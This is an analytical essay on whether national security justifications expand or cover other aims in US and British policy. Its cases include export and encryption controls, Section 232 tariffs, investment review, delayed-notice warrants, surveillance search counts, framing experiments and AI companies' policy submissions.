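Yandle had concluded that regulators try to minimise their own costs, such as the cost of making a mistake or annoying a legislator. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could lead an official to convert an old power. Suppose that passing a new law would cost the official 100 in time and political effort. Stretching an existing security power would cost 10, plus a loss of 150 if a court struck the measure down. If *p* is the chance of defeat in court, the expected cost of stretching is

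10 + 150*p*

This is less than 100 when *p* is below 0.6, so an official would stretch the old power even with a 55 per cent chance of defeat.

Suppose that a second power could achieve much of the same result if the first one failed, so that the loss from defeat would be only 50. The total expected loss becomes 10 + 50*p*, which can never exceed 60, so stretching the first power is the better option even when defeat is certain. With the other numbers unchanged, the courts stop being a deterrent once the loss from defeat falls below 90. The US government had such a fallback when the Supreme Court ruled against tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It still had other tariff powers, including Section 232, a 1962 provision on imports that threaten national security.

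The calculation also qualifies Mahoney and Thelen's table, in which conversion is unlikely where opponents can easily block change. Opponents who can block only new legislation make conversion more attractive, because legislation becomes harder to pass. To prevent conversion, they must also be able to block the reinterpretation of existing rules. Mahoney and Thelen allow for this when they note that someone with a veto over one institution may have none over another.

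The model is greatly simplified. It assumes that the legislature would pass the new law and that both routes bring the same benefit, although a new law usually has a firmer legal footing. It leaves out the years that a measure may run before a court rules on it. It includes only the official's burdens, although the people subject to an unlawful measure may bear much larger ones. It also leaves out other reasons officials may refuse to stretch a power, such as respect for the law or fear that legislators will write the next law more narrowly, and the option of lowering the chance of defeat by stretching a power less.

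### Measures with openly mixed aims

Sometimes legislators combine security with other goals from the start. The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 funded most of the American interstate network and renamed it the National System of Interstate and Defense Highways. President Eisenhower's arguments for the network included road safety, growing traffic and the evacuation of cities in an atomic attack. The defence argument probably did not decide the outcome. Eisenhower had already used it in 1955, when the House of Representatives voted down that year's highway bills, largely because of disagreements over who would pay. The 1956 act passed easily after Congress agreed to fund the roads by taxing their users.

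The security label probably did more for the National Defense Education Act of 1958. Proposals for general federal aid to schools had repeatedly failed in the House, amid disputes over racial segregation, religious schools and federal control. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Senate committee clerk Stewart McClure suggested to the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, that an education bill might pass if they called it a defence bill. The act passed the next year and funded student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. McClure's advice shows that at least one insider thought the label would win votes, but it may not have been decisive, since Sputnik had also made Americans worry about their schools.

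Such measures can be well defended. A road can carry both tanks and commuters, and legislators who care about different uses can honestly vote for the same bill. When the text states both goals, nobody can fairly complain later that one was added quietly. Whether the security label is deceptive depends on whether the people using it believe it and whether they hide their other goals. The highway act does well on both counts. The education act is less clear, because its supporters had different motives. Many sincerely feared falling behind the Soviet Union in science, but for those who had always wanted federal aid to education, security was closer to a pretext. Still, the act stated plainly what the money was for.

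The label also had a drawback, because students who took the loans had to sign an affidavit that they did not support any organisation seeking to overthrow the government. Several universities refused to take part in the loan programme, and Congress repealed the requirement in 1962.

### Quah's framework

Roads and education would probably have been sound investments without the Cold War, but many security measures have less obvious economic value. In *Correlating Economic and National Security Under Intensifying Great Power Rivalry*, the economist Danny Quah (2025) asks how to tell whether national security is guiding good economic policy or providing cover for unsound practice. He argues, contrary to the textbook view, that a country can gain security without giving up prosperity. His model contains two kinds of policy that strengthen security. *Industry-enabling* policies also raise the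 economy's productive capability, as a subsidy for technology with civilian and military uses might. *Industry-disrupting* policies reduce it, for example by taxing imports and spending the proceeds on munitions.

A government with a limited budget chooses the mix of policies that maximises

(1 − λ)*y* + λ*S*

where *y* is economic performance, *S* is national security and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the government gives to security. While λ is low, the government spends everything on enabling policies, and small changes in its concern make no difference. Above a certain threshold, it abruptly adopts disrupting policies and cuts back the enabling ones. If two rival powers each raise λ to match the other, both can end up poorer and neither any safer.

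How much security benefit a policy needs depends on what it does to productive capability. An enabling policy can be worth having on economic grounds alone. A disrupting policy needs a security benefit large enough to outweigh the economic harm, so its defenders should have to say what the danger is and how the policy reduces it. Policies on the same technology can differ in their economic effects. Armstrong and Quah (2025) write that, in current policy discussions, advancing security through technologies with both civilian and military uses is the same as advancing economic performance. That may be true of a subsidy, but an export ban on the same technology reduces its makers' sales.

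The framework is much weaker at detecting policies that use security as cover. Quah assumes that every policy in the model improves security, but these policies may not improve it at all. The weight λ is also hard to observe. He suggests judging it from news media, public perception and policymakers' accounts, which someone seeking cover would try to influence. His draft, marked preliminary and incomplete, has headings for case studies of Japan and of the American review of Nippon Steel's investment, but almost no text under them.

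According to the draft, governments around the world announced $1,720 billion in subsidies in 2024 and gave national security or geopolitics as the official reason for $102 billion of it, compared with $545 billion for strategic competitiveness and $318 billion for climate change. Governments gave several reasons for some subsidies, and an official reason may be a pretext. Even so, governments evidently subsidise a great deal of industry without mentioning security.

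## Case histories: export controls, tariffs and investment review

The United States has used security powers over trade and investment for decades, and their original texts survive, so readers can compare what Congress wrote with what officials later did. The results differ from one power to the next, and a control on encryption became much narrower.

### Export controls from 1949 to 2018

The *Export Control Act of 1949* let the US president prohibit or curtail exports of any articles, materials or supplies, including technical data. Its three stated purposes were to protect the domestic economy from "the excessive drain of scarce materials" and from inflation caused by foreign demand, to further American foreign policy, and to keep watch over exports that mattered to national security. Economic protection was therefore an aim from the start, listed before security, though it meant preventing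 shortages and inflation rather than keeping American firms ahead of foreign ones.

In *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the historians John Krige and Mario Daniels treat commercial advantage as a late addition to the aims of export controls, although concern for the domestic economy was always present. They write that by the 1970s the main goal was to stay at least one generation ahead of competitors and enemies in militarily significant technology. In the 1980s, the rise of Japan's semiconductor industry persuaded American policymakers that military strength also depended on commercial success, and they widened the definition of national security to include "economic security".

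The security and commercial purposes of American export controls are hard to separate, since a technological lead over the Soviet Union was usually also a lead over Western Europe. Krige and Daniels cite a 1984 internal memo in which the British computer maker ICL complained of American "technological imperialism" and suggested that the controls were protecting American firms' lead over their Western competitors. A rival's memo is weak evidence of what officials intended, but it shows that allies had noticed the commercial effect.

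Economic security could also justify fewer controls. In *Roundtable XXIV-8* (Epstein, Link and colleagues, 2022), a discussion of Daniels and Krige's book on the subject, Stefan Link points out that the Reagan administration used the idea to defend closer oversight of foreign investment and public support for chipmaking, whereas the Clinton administration used it to remove export controls, arguing that military supremacy required companies that could win world markets. He adds that by 1983 semiconductor executives were attacking the whole system of export controls. This counts against a simple bootlegger explanation, because the industry the controls supposedly favoured wanted to be rid of them.

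Mark Wilson, who reviewed the book alongside Epstein and colleagues, thought it did not adequately support its claim that regulation had grown since the 1940s. The available figures don't show whether it had. The book estimates that 12 per cent of exports needed an individual licence in 1966, and that 40 per cent needed government approval in the mid-1980s. But Daniels and Krige's reply cites an official who told Congress in 1979 that more than 95 per cent of exports went out under a general licence, which required no specific approval. Unless these figures measure different things, the share needing approval had fallen below 5 per cent by 1979 and then rose to 40 per cent within a few years.

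Human rights controls were justified under the foreign policy purpose of US export law. The Export Administration Act of 1979 required licences for police equipment that foreign governments might use for repression, and in October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to 28 Chinese police bodies and companies over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The 1949 wording of the foreign policy purpose was broad enough to cover these controls, although Congress probably had something else in mind, since its stated findings connect foreign policy with how scarce American goods were distributed among importing countries. This case is best classed as original breadth, and officials openly gave human rights as their reason.

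The 1979 act lapsed repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* explains that Congress renewed it for short periods, the last of which ended in August 2001, and that presidents kept the licensing system going under IEEPA, the emergency powers law, when the act was not in force. For most of the 17 years after August 2001, a declared emergency was the legal basis for routine export licensing. Congress ended this arrangement with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date.

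In the 2018 act, Congress also openly changed the stated purposes of the existing export control system. It dropped short supply, named human rights and democracy as part of foreign policy, and added strengthening the defence industrial base. It also declared that national security requires American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Whether a later control has expanded in aim therefore depends on which act it is compared with. A control meant to preserve a technological lead goes beyond the purposes of 1949 but falls within the text of 2018. The 2018 act is also the basis for later controls on AI chips.

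Most export controls would be hard to defend solely as a way of gaining commercial advantage, because they cost American firms sales that foreign competitors can often make instead. The case for them therefore has to depend heavily on security.

### How encryption controls narrowed

During the Cold War, the United States classed encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a State Department licence, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, strongly influenced who got one. The aim was to keep strong codes away from the governments and groups whose messages the agency wanted to read. In the early 1990s, companies could export mass-market software with encryption fairly easily only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key is 65,536 times as hard to guess as a 40-bit one.

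The internet made this specialist rule a commercial problem. Browsers and online payments needed encryption, and companies had to maintain two versions of a product or sell everyone the weaker one. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days, using computers at his workplace and other institutions.

The Clinton administration first tried to trade looser export controls for access to encryption keys. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list and let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing "key recovery", a means for officials with legal authority to obtain the keys. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wanted key recovery for criminal cases. American law did not limit encryption within the United States, but companies would probably have built key recovery into the products they sold there too. The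 aim of the export controls had expanded from protecting foreign intelligence gathering to include domestic policing.

Software companies, cryptographers and civil liberties groups all opposed the policy. In 1996 a National Research Council committee that included former senior security officials strengthened their case by concluding that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and recommending that the controls be relaxed step by step. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. The next year researchers counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. More than 250 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, sponsored a bill to free most encryption exports. A federal appeals panel ruled that the controls on source code violated free speech, although the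 court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case.

In September 1999 the administration agreed to relax its controls on encryption exports. Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could export retail encryption of any strength after a single technical review, except to a few countries that the United States regarded as sponsors of terrorism. Some reporting duties remained.

Several pressures peaked in the same year, so it is hard to say which was decisive. Foreign products had weakened the rule's security benefit, and a wealthy industry bore its cost. Companies defending their sales and civil liberties groups defending privacy also formed a bootlegger-and-Baptist coalition, in this case against a security measure. Perhaps most usefully, opponents could argue on security grounds too, because strong encryption also protects banks, hospitals and power networks from attack. Officials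 could therefore relax the rule without conceding that foreign intelligence had stopped mattering. Critics of a security measure may find it easier to win when they can point to a danger the measure itself creates.

### Section 232 and the steel tariffs

Section 232 of the *Trade Expansion Act of 1962* allows the president to restrict imports that threaten to impair national security. The section was a safeguard in an act mainly about freer trade. It required officials to consider the production and workers that national defence would need. They also had to recognise "the close relation of the economic welfare of the Nation to our national security", and take account of unemployment, lost government revenue and the loss of skills or investment that excessive imports might cause. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Customs Duties* title, keeps this instruction. However, the secretary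 of commerce, whose department exists to promote American business, now conducts the investigations that the head of the Office of Emergency Planning conducted in 1962.

Governments at first made little use of this breadth. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026), the 24 investigations or related actions between 1962 and 1995 produced eight findings of a threat, seven about petroleum and one about machine tools. Two more investigations followed before 2017, and one found a threat. The first Trump administration completed seven and found a threat in six. The second had launched 13 by early September 2026 and announced the results of nine, all of which found a threat. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that officials need not announce a negative finding, but even if the other four investigations found no threat, nine of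 the 13 would have found one. Practice changed a great deal while the wording of the law stayed nearly the same, which fits Mahoney and Thelen's idea of conversion.

The Commerce Department's steel inquiry of 2017 and 2018 used the broad reading of national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Effect of Imports of Steel on the National Security* (2018) includes the "general security and welfare of certain industries" that the economy and government need for their minimum operations, even if defence does not need them. Commerce had used the same definition in 2001, in a narrower inquiry that recommended no action. In the later inquiry, it estimated that critical industries used 54 million metric tons of steel a year, while American mills were already making about 82 million. It still set a production target of roughly 91 million, or 80 per cent of the mills' capacity, because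 it judged that they needed this level to stay profitable and keep investing.

The defence secretary, James Mattis, accepted only part of the argument. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Response to Steel and Aluminum Policy Recommendations*, he agreed that imports based on unfair trade practices impaired national security. But he put military needs at about 3 per cent of American output for each metal and saw no risk to defence supplies. He worried about harm to allies and preferred targeted tariffs to global ones. President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium from 23 March 2018, with temporary exemptions for several countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Investigations* (2018).

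The steel tariffs do fairly well on the first four steps of the test. The law required officials to weigh the health of domestic industries, and they said they were doing so. Conditions had also changed since 2001, because world steelmaking capacity more than doubled between 2000 and 2016 while demand grew far more slowly. The fifth step is harder for the tariffs to pass. Commerce itself noted that six earlier presidents, from Nixon to George W. Bush, had restricted steel imports under various laws. Protection for steel therefore long predated the security justification, which gave it another legal route.

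The industry later passed the 80 per cent target for at least a week, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. industry exceeds steel capacity utilization level outlined in Section 232 report*. One week is not a lasting average, so keeping the tariffs does not by itself show that the government had another aim. But the government then raised the tariffs and applied them to many more goods. Covington reports that officials added more than 400 products made with steel or aluminium in August 2025, and that by April 2026 the main rate was 50 per cent on steel, aluminium and copper. An official who relies on the original aim should be able to explain why the earlier rate was too low to meet it.

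### Lumber, furniture and kitchen cabinets

In September 2025 Trump used Section 232 to impose tariffs on wood products. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Addresses the Threat to National Security*, gives the purpose as "to bolster American industry and protect national security". The tariffs took effect on 14 October 2025, with increases on two products due the following January. Trump then postponed the increases for a year, citing productive negotiations with trading partners (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Adjusts Imports of Timber*, 2025).

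| Product | Rate from October 2025 | Rate due on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Softwood lumber | 10% | 10% |
| Certain upholstered furniture | 25% | 30% |
| Kitchen cabinets and vanities | 25% | 50% |

Britain, the European Union and Japan have lower tariff ceilings under their trade deals, but Canada does not. *U.S. tariffs squeeze Canadian cabinet makers facing doubling of Trump duty*, a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg on 5 November 2026, described the rise in the US duty on cabinets to 50 per cent as still due to go ahead. Cabico, a large cabinet maker in Quebec, had laid off more than a quarter of its 700 employees and was reluctantly considering production in the United States.

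The official security reasoning is mostly about lumber. The White House says that the armed forces spend over $10 billion a year on construction and are testing new wood products, that foreign subsidies undercut American producers, and that reliance on imports leaves the country open to disruption. It also says that American mills could in practice supply 95 per cent of the softwood the country used in 2024. It gives no defence use for kitchen cabinets or upholstered chairs. Yet the tariff rate is lowest for lumber and highest for cabinets, which is the opposite of what the defence argument would suggest, even though separate anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on Canadian lumber explain part of the difference and orders for cabinets support demand for American wood.

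The cabinet tariff benefits an organised domestic industry. In *AKCA Puts Cabinet Importers on Notice* (2026), the industry's group, the American Kitchen Cabinet Alliance, welcomed strict enforcement against importers who evaded the duties. As with Yandle's examples, this does not show that the industry caused the policy. The statute probably permits the tariff, since it mentions the economic welfare of individual industries without requiring that they supply the military. But on the fifth step, the tariff seems to depend on its security justification. Its economic goal may be legitimate, but the tariff should have to compete with other ways of helping the industry.

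### Industrial capacity as a security need

Defenders of these measures make the serious argument that civilian customers have to pay for industrial capacity that defence may one day need. A country at war can't quickly rebuild a steel mill that closed ten years earlier, and peacetime military orders are too small to keep one open. The idea is much older than Section 232. In his contribution to Epstein and colleagues, Link quotes the Japanese economist Arisawa Hiromi, who argued that a country could not make advanced weapons without its own heavy machinery, vehicle and chemical industries. Mattis's 3 per cent figure is a weaker objection than it first appears, because it describes peacetime needs and leaves out power grids, water systems and transport.

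The steel and aluminium tariffs also had support outside the administration. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, called for them in *Trump must act now to protect U.S. steel and aluminum*, stressing foreign overcapacity and tens of thousands of workers' jobs. The Heritage Foundation opposed them in *President Should Reject Flawed Commerce Report on Steel Tariffs* (2018), accusing the government of restricting useful imports "under the guise of national security". Neither the workers' interest nor the accusation settles whether the country needs the domestic production capacity.

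To provide better evidence, officials could take a particular emergency and estimate which grades of steel the country would need, how much of each, how long closed plants would take to reopen, and what allies could supply in the meantime. If the shortfall is large and a tariff closes it more cheaply than stockpiles, subsidies or guaranteed purchases, the security case is strong. If officials cannot identify a shortfall, or if they favour products with the best-connected producers over those with the greatest defence use, protectionism is the better explanation. If the tariff is meant for security, officials should also ease it when the shortfall closes.

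Officials have sometimes named more specific threats. In October 2026 the Commerce Department found a threat from imported wind turbines, citing weaknesses that could allow remote access to their electronics and interference with radar, according to Newsroom America's *Trump Reshuffles Section 338 Canada Tariff List* (2026). Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026) describes findings about sensitive data as well as dependence on imports. Neither inquiry led to immediate tariffs. A tariff would be a crude remedy for remote access anyway, because it raises the price of an insecure device without making the device safer.

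### Investment review

The same argument about economic strength has spread to corporate deals. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign investments for security risks, and the president can block or unwind a deal. *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang, 2023) uses its title phrase to describe the recent expansion of such review to more cross-border deals than ever before. In 2018 Congress extended the committee's jurisdiction to some real estate near sensitive sites, and to non-controlling investments in businesses that handle critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The government has also ordered a Chinese company to give up the dating app Grindr and blocked a robotics joint venture in China.

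The number of deals the committee reviews each year has grown less sharply than Eichensehr and Hwang suggest when they contrast a small number historically with hundreds more recently. An earlier count that they cite found more than 1,800 filings between 1998 and about 2009, or over 150 a year. Only 37 of those filings led to an in-depth review. Because filings so outnumbered in-depth reviews, measuring the growth of review requires comparing the same stage of the process in both periods.

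Investment review also had both economic and military motives from the start. By their account, the first deal the committee reviewed was the proposed sale of Fairchild Semiconductor to Japan's Fujitsu in 1987. Japan was an ally, but the Reagan administration feared for America's development of computers and robotics. "Economic security" entered export control policy in the same years.

Most of what followed was an expansion of reach. Grindr makes no weapons, but it holds intimate information that a foreign government could use to blackmail officials or soldiers, a kind of threat that hardly existed before people carried phones with dating apps. The expansion also fits Koops's definition of function creep poorly, since Congress debated and passed the wider jurisdiction. But outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular intervention kept to the original aim, because the committee does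 not confirm which deals it is reviewing or disclose the risks it finds.

This secrecy accounts for many of the problems that Eichensehr and Hwang describe. Companies normally reduce the risk of later disputes by spending more on negotiating and drafting a contract. That works badly when the committee may intervene unpredictably, even after a deal has closed. Eichensehr and Hwang also expect broad security claims to test judges' traditional deference to the executive, and they ask whether allies who copied the American system, partly at American urging, will use it against American investors. These problems are plausible but largely unmeasured, and Eichensehr and Hwang leave the effect on the number of deals for further research. The benefits of investment review are no easier to measure, because the public sees nothing when a review prevents espionage.

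### The limits of case histories

The choice of cases is skewed, as it is in studies of securitising moves, because few people write books about a power that officials used for its original purpose for 50 years. Encryption partly corrects for this, but it is only one case. The histories are also all American, and the US president has unusually broad authority over trade.

Motives are harder to establish than the wording of documents. Wilson criticised Daniels and Krige for relying mainly on published reports and hearings, and they accepted that this limited much of their book. Public documents record the reasons officials were willing to give, so a successful pretext would look the same in them as a sincere aim. Private papers and interviews can help, but most of that material for the tariffs of 2025 will not be available for years.

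A single case also cannot show what would have happened without the security justification. Earlier presidents had protected steel under other laws, and the president might have done the same in 2018 if Section 232 had never existed.

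## Counts, survey experiments and text analysis

Researchers have counted how often officials use security powers for other goals, and have run experiments to test whether describing a measure as security changes people's opinions of it. Others have analysed the wording of laws and lobbying documents.

### Delayed-notice search warrants

Police who search an American home under a warrant normally have to tell the occupant. Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, lets a judge delay that notice if it might, for example, endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee or lead to the destruction of evidence. Critics call these searches "sneak and peek".

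Agents made little use of section 213 at first. Witmer-Rich (2014), in *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches*, worked out from Justice Department surveys that judges issued 47 delayed-notice warrants between the Act's passage in October 2001 and the end of March 2003. Later totals are far higher:

| Fiscal year | New warrants | Share for drug offences |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 419 | 72% |
| 2010 | 2,379 | 74% |
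| 2013 | 6,480 | 80% |
| 2020 | 19,478 | 71% |
| 2023 | 16,987 | 72% |

The figures for 2007 and 2010 are Witmer-Rich's counts of warrants granted. The later figures count requests, which differ little from warrants granted because judges refuse fewer than 1 per cent of requests. The last two figures come from the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2020* and *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*.

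For 2013, critics usually quote the larger figure of 11,129 requests, of which 9,401 (84 per cent) concerned drugs and 51 (0.5 per cent) concerned terrorism. That total, from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*, combines 6,480 requests for new warrants with 4,649 requests to extend the delay on earlier ones. Among the new warrants alone, 80 per cent concerned drugs and 0.6 per cent terrorism. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) compared the 11,129 requests with the 47 early searches, but the first figure includes extensions and covers 12 months, while the second covers 17 months. Comparing only new warrants per year is fairer and still shows a nearly 200-fold increase, from about 33 to 6,480.

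*The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) reports nearly 20,000 warrants and fewer than 250 terrorism investigations for fiscal 2020. The ratio of investigations to warrants is slightly over 1 per cent, but this is not terrorism's share of the warrants, because a single investigation can involve several. By 2023, requests for new warrants had fallen by 13 per cent, and about 12,200 of them concerned drugs.

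EFF concluded that a power meant for exceptional circumstances had become an everyday investigative tool, and that claims about terrorism had been false. But the power was broad from the start, because the text of section 213 covers evidence of any federal crime. Some legislators objected to this before the vote. Jerrold Nadler, whose district included the World Trade Center site, asked what delaying notice in all criminal investigations had to do with terrorism.

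The government was also open about the other uses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Delayed Notice Search Warrants* (2004) gave more examples from drug cases than from terrorism cases. In one drug case, agents followed a car carrying 30,000 ecstasy tablets across the Canadian border, drove it away while the driver was in a restaurant, and scattered broken glass so he would think thieves had taken it. They arrested more than 130 people a few weeks later.

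In 2009 Senator Russ Feingold, who had cast the only Senate vote against the Act, confronted David Kris of the Justice Department with the latest figures. Only three of the 763 requests for these warrants in fiscal 2008 concerned terrorism. Kris said he was not surprised, because the power was meant for criminal cases and intelligence agents had a separate law that let them keep searches secret altogether. He added that section 213 had written into statute what two appeals courts already allowed. Feingold answered that the government had not sold it to the public that way. As late as 2005, the department's website had presented the power as a way to investigate without tipping off terrorists.

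The counts support Kris's account of what the power was for. If its aim had gradually expanded, terrorism should have made up a large share of early warrants and a shrinking share of later ones. The first official figures on offences cover seven months of 2006, when judges granted 87 warrants, 65 of them for drugs and none for terrorism. Drugs have accounted for 70 to 80 per cent of warrants in most years since. No similar breakdown exists for the first four years, but there were so few warrants then that a change of purpose would have involved a small number of cases.

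Feingold had better evidence when he disputed the claim that Congress had merely codified existing law. Two appeals courts had said that the first delay should normally last no more than seven days. Congress instead allowed a "reasonable period", and in 2005 set a limit of 30 days that judges could extend. Witmer-Rich also points out that Congress adopted the less demanding of two competing standards for justifying a delay. Representative Bobby Scott, an opponent, said that a bill limited to terrorism could have passed three or four weeks earlier without much discussion. The general criminal powers were therefore the contested part, and they became law in a bill that few members wanted to be seen opposing after the attacks.

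The rise in warrants may also be a poor measure of how often agents secretly enter homes. Section 213 applies to any warrant with delayed notice, including a warrant to track a phone or read someone's email. Witmer-Rich explains that investigators often tracked phones under court orders that were easier to get and were not counted in these totals. When some judges began to require warrants, the same tracking began to be counted. One judge estimated in 2011 that federal courts approved 20,000 to 30,000 tracking requests a year. If a quarter of those had moved to warrants, they would have added 5,000 to 7,500 to the count, about as many as the total for 2012 or 2013. Part of the rise could therefore reflect stronger privacy protection. Witmer-Rich proposed that Congress or the courts address this by reporting physical searches separately.

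### Two counts that fell

British councils' use of covert surveillance declined after a public outcry. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for public bodies that secretly watch people. It let councils authorise surveillance to prevent or detect ordinary crime, although newspapers often described it as an anti-terrorism law, so this law was also broad from the start. In 2008 Poole council in Dorset spent about three weeks following a family to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful. In 2010 the campaign group Big Brother Watch counted 8,575 uses of the Act by councils over two years.

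Parliament then tightened the rules. Since November 2012, councils in England and Wales have needed a magistrate's approval for directed surveillance, which means covertly watching a particular person outside their home. They can use it only to investigate offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, or the sale of alcohol or tobacco to children. According to official inspectors, bodies other than law enforcement agencies authorised directed surveillance nearly 9,900 times in 2008–09 and about 4,400 times in 2013–14.

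The 2012 limits do not fully explain this fall. The numbers had been falling for several years before then, probably because of bad publicity and tighter council budgets, and they include government departments that the limits did not cover. The inspectors also counted authorisations rather than surveillance itself. A council investigating a minor offence could still watch someone without authorisation under the Act, but it would lose the legal protection that authorisation gave.

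The cause is clearer for the FBI's searches for Americans in foreign intelligence data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Some of those communications are with Americans, and FBI staff can search the collected data for an American's name, phone number or email address. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports 119,383 of these searches in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025.

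The decline looks even steeper when measured from 2021, an unusual year for which The Record gives a figure of 2,964,643. CyberScoop reported that 1.9 million searches in the first half of that year concerned one investigation into foreign attempts to hack critical infrastructure. The FBI had also begun to require staff to opt in before a search included Section 702 data, which had previously been easier to search by default.

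The 90 per cent fall between 2023 and 2024 followed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which Congress passed in April 2024 after FBI analysts had repeatedly run improper searches. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, explains that the FBI can no longer search the data solely for evidence of a crime, with limited exceptions. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, staff also need a supervisor or lawyer to approve a search for an American beforehand. The Associated Press' *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025) noted that they must also enter a written justification.

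ODNI attributed the fall largely to technical and policy controls and to staff caution in applying the reforms. If that is right, the reforms discouraged many searches that were still lawful, as well as stopping those that Congress had banned. The counts suggest that approval rules can sharply reduce the use of a security power even when its permitted purposes stay much the same, but they don't show whether the FBI missed anything important by searching less.

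The permitted purposes also grew in this case. The 2024 Act expanded the definition of foreign intelligence to include international trafficking in drugs that drive overdose deaths. In February 2025, the special court that supervises this surveillance rejected the government's first plan for collecting such information because two agencies' procedures did not adequately protect Americans. It approved an amended plan in April. Only the CIA and the NSA receive the data collected under that plan, so a count of FBI searches would not show any use of the data for this new purpose.

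Across the whole programme, the estimated number of foreign targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of search terms about Americans that the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center used or approved roughly doubled, from 3,755 to 7,724. ODNI links this partly to cyber threats. The figures do not show that those agencies took over searches the FBI had stopped making.

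### Does the security label persuade people?

Counts can show how officials use a power once they have it, but not whether security language helped them get it. Stéphane Baele and Catarina Thomson argued in 2017 that securitisation scholars should run more experiments to test this. Most studies infer an audience's acceptance from what governments later managed to do, while an experiment can measure it directly.

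The Pew Research Center ran a survey experiment in July 2013, a few weeks after the Snowden leaks. It asked 2,002 American adults about government collection of phone and internet data, describing the programme differently to different people. When the question mentioned anti-terrorism efforts, 35 per cent favoured the programme, compared with 26 per cent when it did not. Mentioning court approval raised support from 25 to 37 per cent, a similar or slightly larger effect.

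If each wording went to about 1,000 people, the standard error of the nine-point difference is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 1,000) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percentage points. The true effect of mentioning terrorism therefore probably lies between 5 and 13 points, or in a somewhat wider range after allowing for the survey's weighting. This is large enough to matter in a close debate, but most people did not favour the programme even when they heard about terrorism. Assurances about safeguards may win as much support as warnings about the threat, which is relevant to any security measure whose limits officials later loosen.

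Security language can also backfire. For a 2012 paper, Teresa Myers and colleagues showed a representative online sample of 1,127 Americans a news article about the risks of climate change to the environment, public health or national security, along with the benefits of taking action. The public health article was the most likely to produce emotions consistent with support for action, such as hope. The security article seemed to anger people who already doubted or dismissed climate change, the group advocates had hoped security language would win over.

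The researchers were cautious about this reverse effect, which concerns feelings rather than support for a specific law. A plausible explanation is that sceptical readers saw the security argument as an attempt to manipulate them. If so, the label might work best on issues that people already see as security matters, and worst on people who suspect that someone is using it for an issue that has little to do with security. That would fit Balzacq's argument that the effect depends on the audience as well as the words.

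Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Every participant read that analysts believed the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some then read a nationalist argument for staying ahead, some a warning about the risks of the race, and others an appeal to common humanity. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. The extra messages had little effect on their answers.

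This null result has two limits. The comparison group also read about an arms race, so the experiment tested arguments about the race rather than the effect of mentioning it. It also took place years before most Americans had used a chatbot, when few had firm opinions on AI policy. A better test today would describe one measure, such as mandatory testing of frontier models, and vary whether its purpose is to prevent accidents, stop terrorists or stay ahead of China. The researcher could then ask the same people whether they would still support the measure if officials used it for one of the other purposes. Most framing experiments measure only the initial reaction, while this follow-up question would test whether people accept expansion.

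Even strong effects on the public might not carry over to policymakers. Legislators hear from experts and lobbyists, and most of what they hear comes from people with a stake in the outcome, including the companies they are deciding how to regulate. They may also support a security measure because they fear blame after an attack, whatever voters say in a survey.

### Company submissions on the AI Action Plan

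*Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes companies that tied specific requests to national security when the US government invited comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said state AI laws could weaken competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, arguing that a single national framework could focus on security while letting American innovation thrive.

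Anthropic's submission shows why security language alone is a poor guide to what a company wants. Anthropic asked the government to remove regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment, and warned that energy shortages could push American developers overseas. But it also called for federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, which would give the government more capacity to check models, including Anthropic's own, for dangers.

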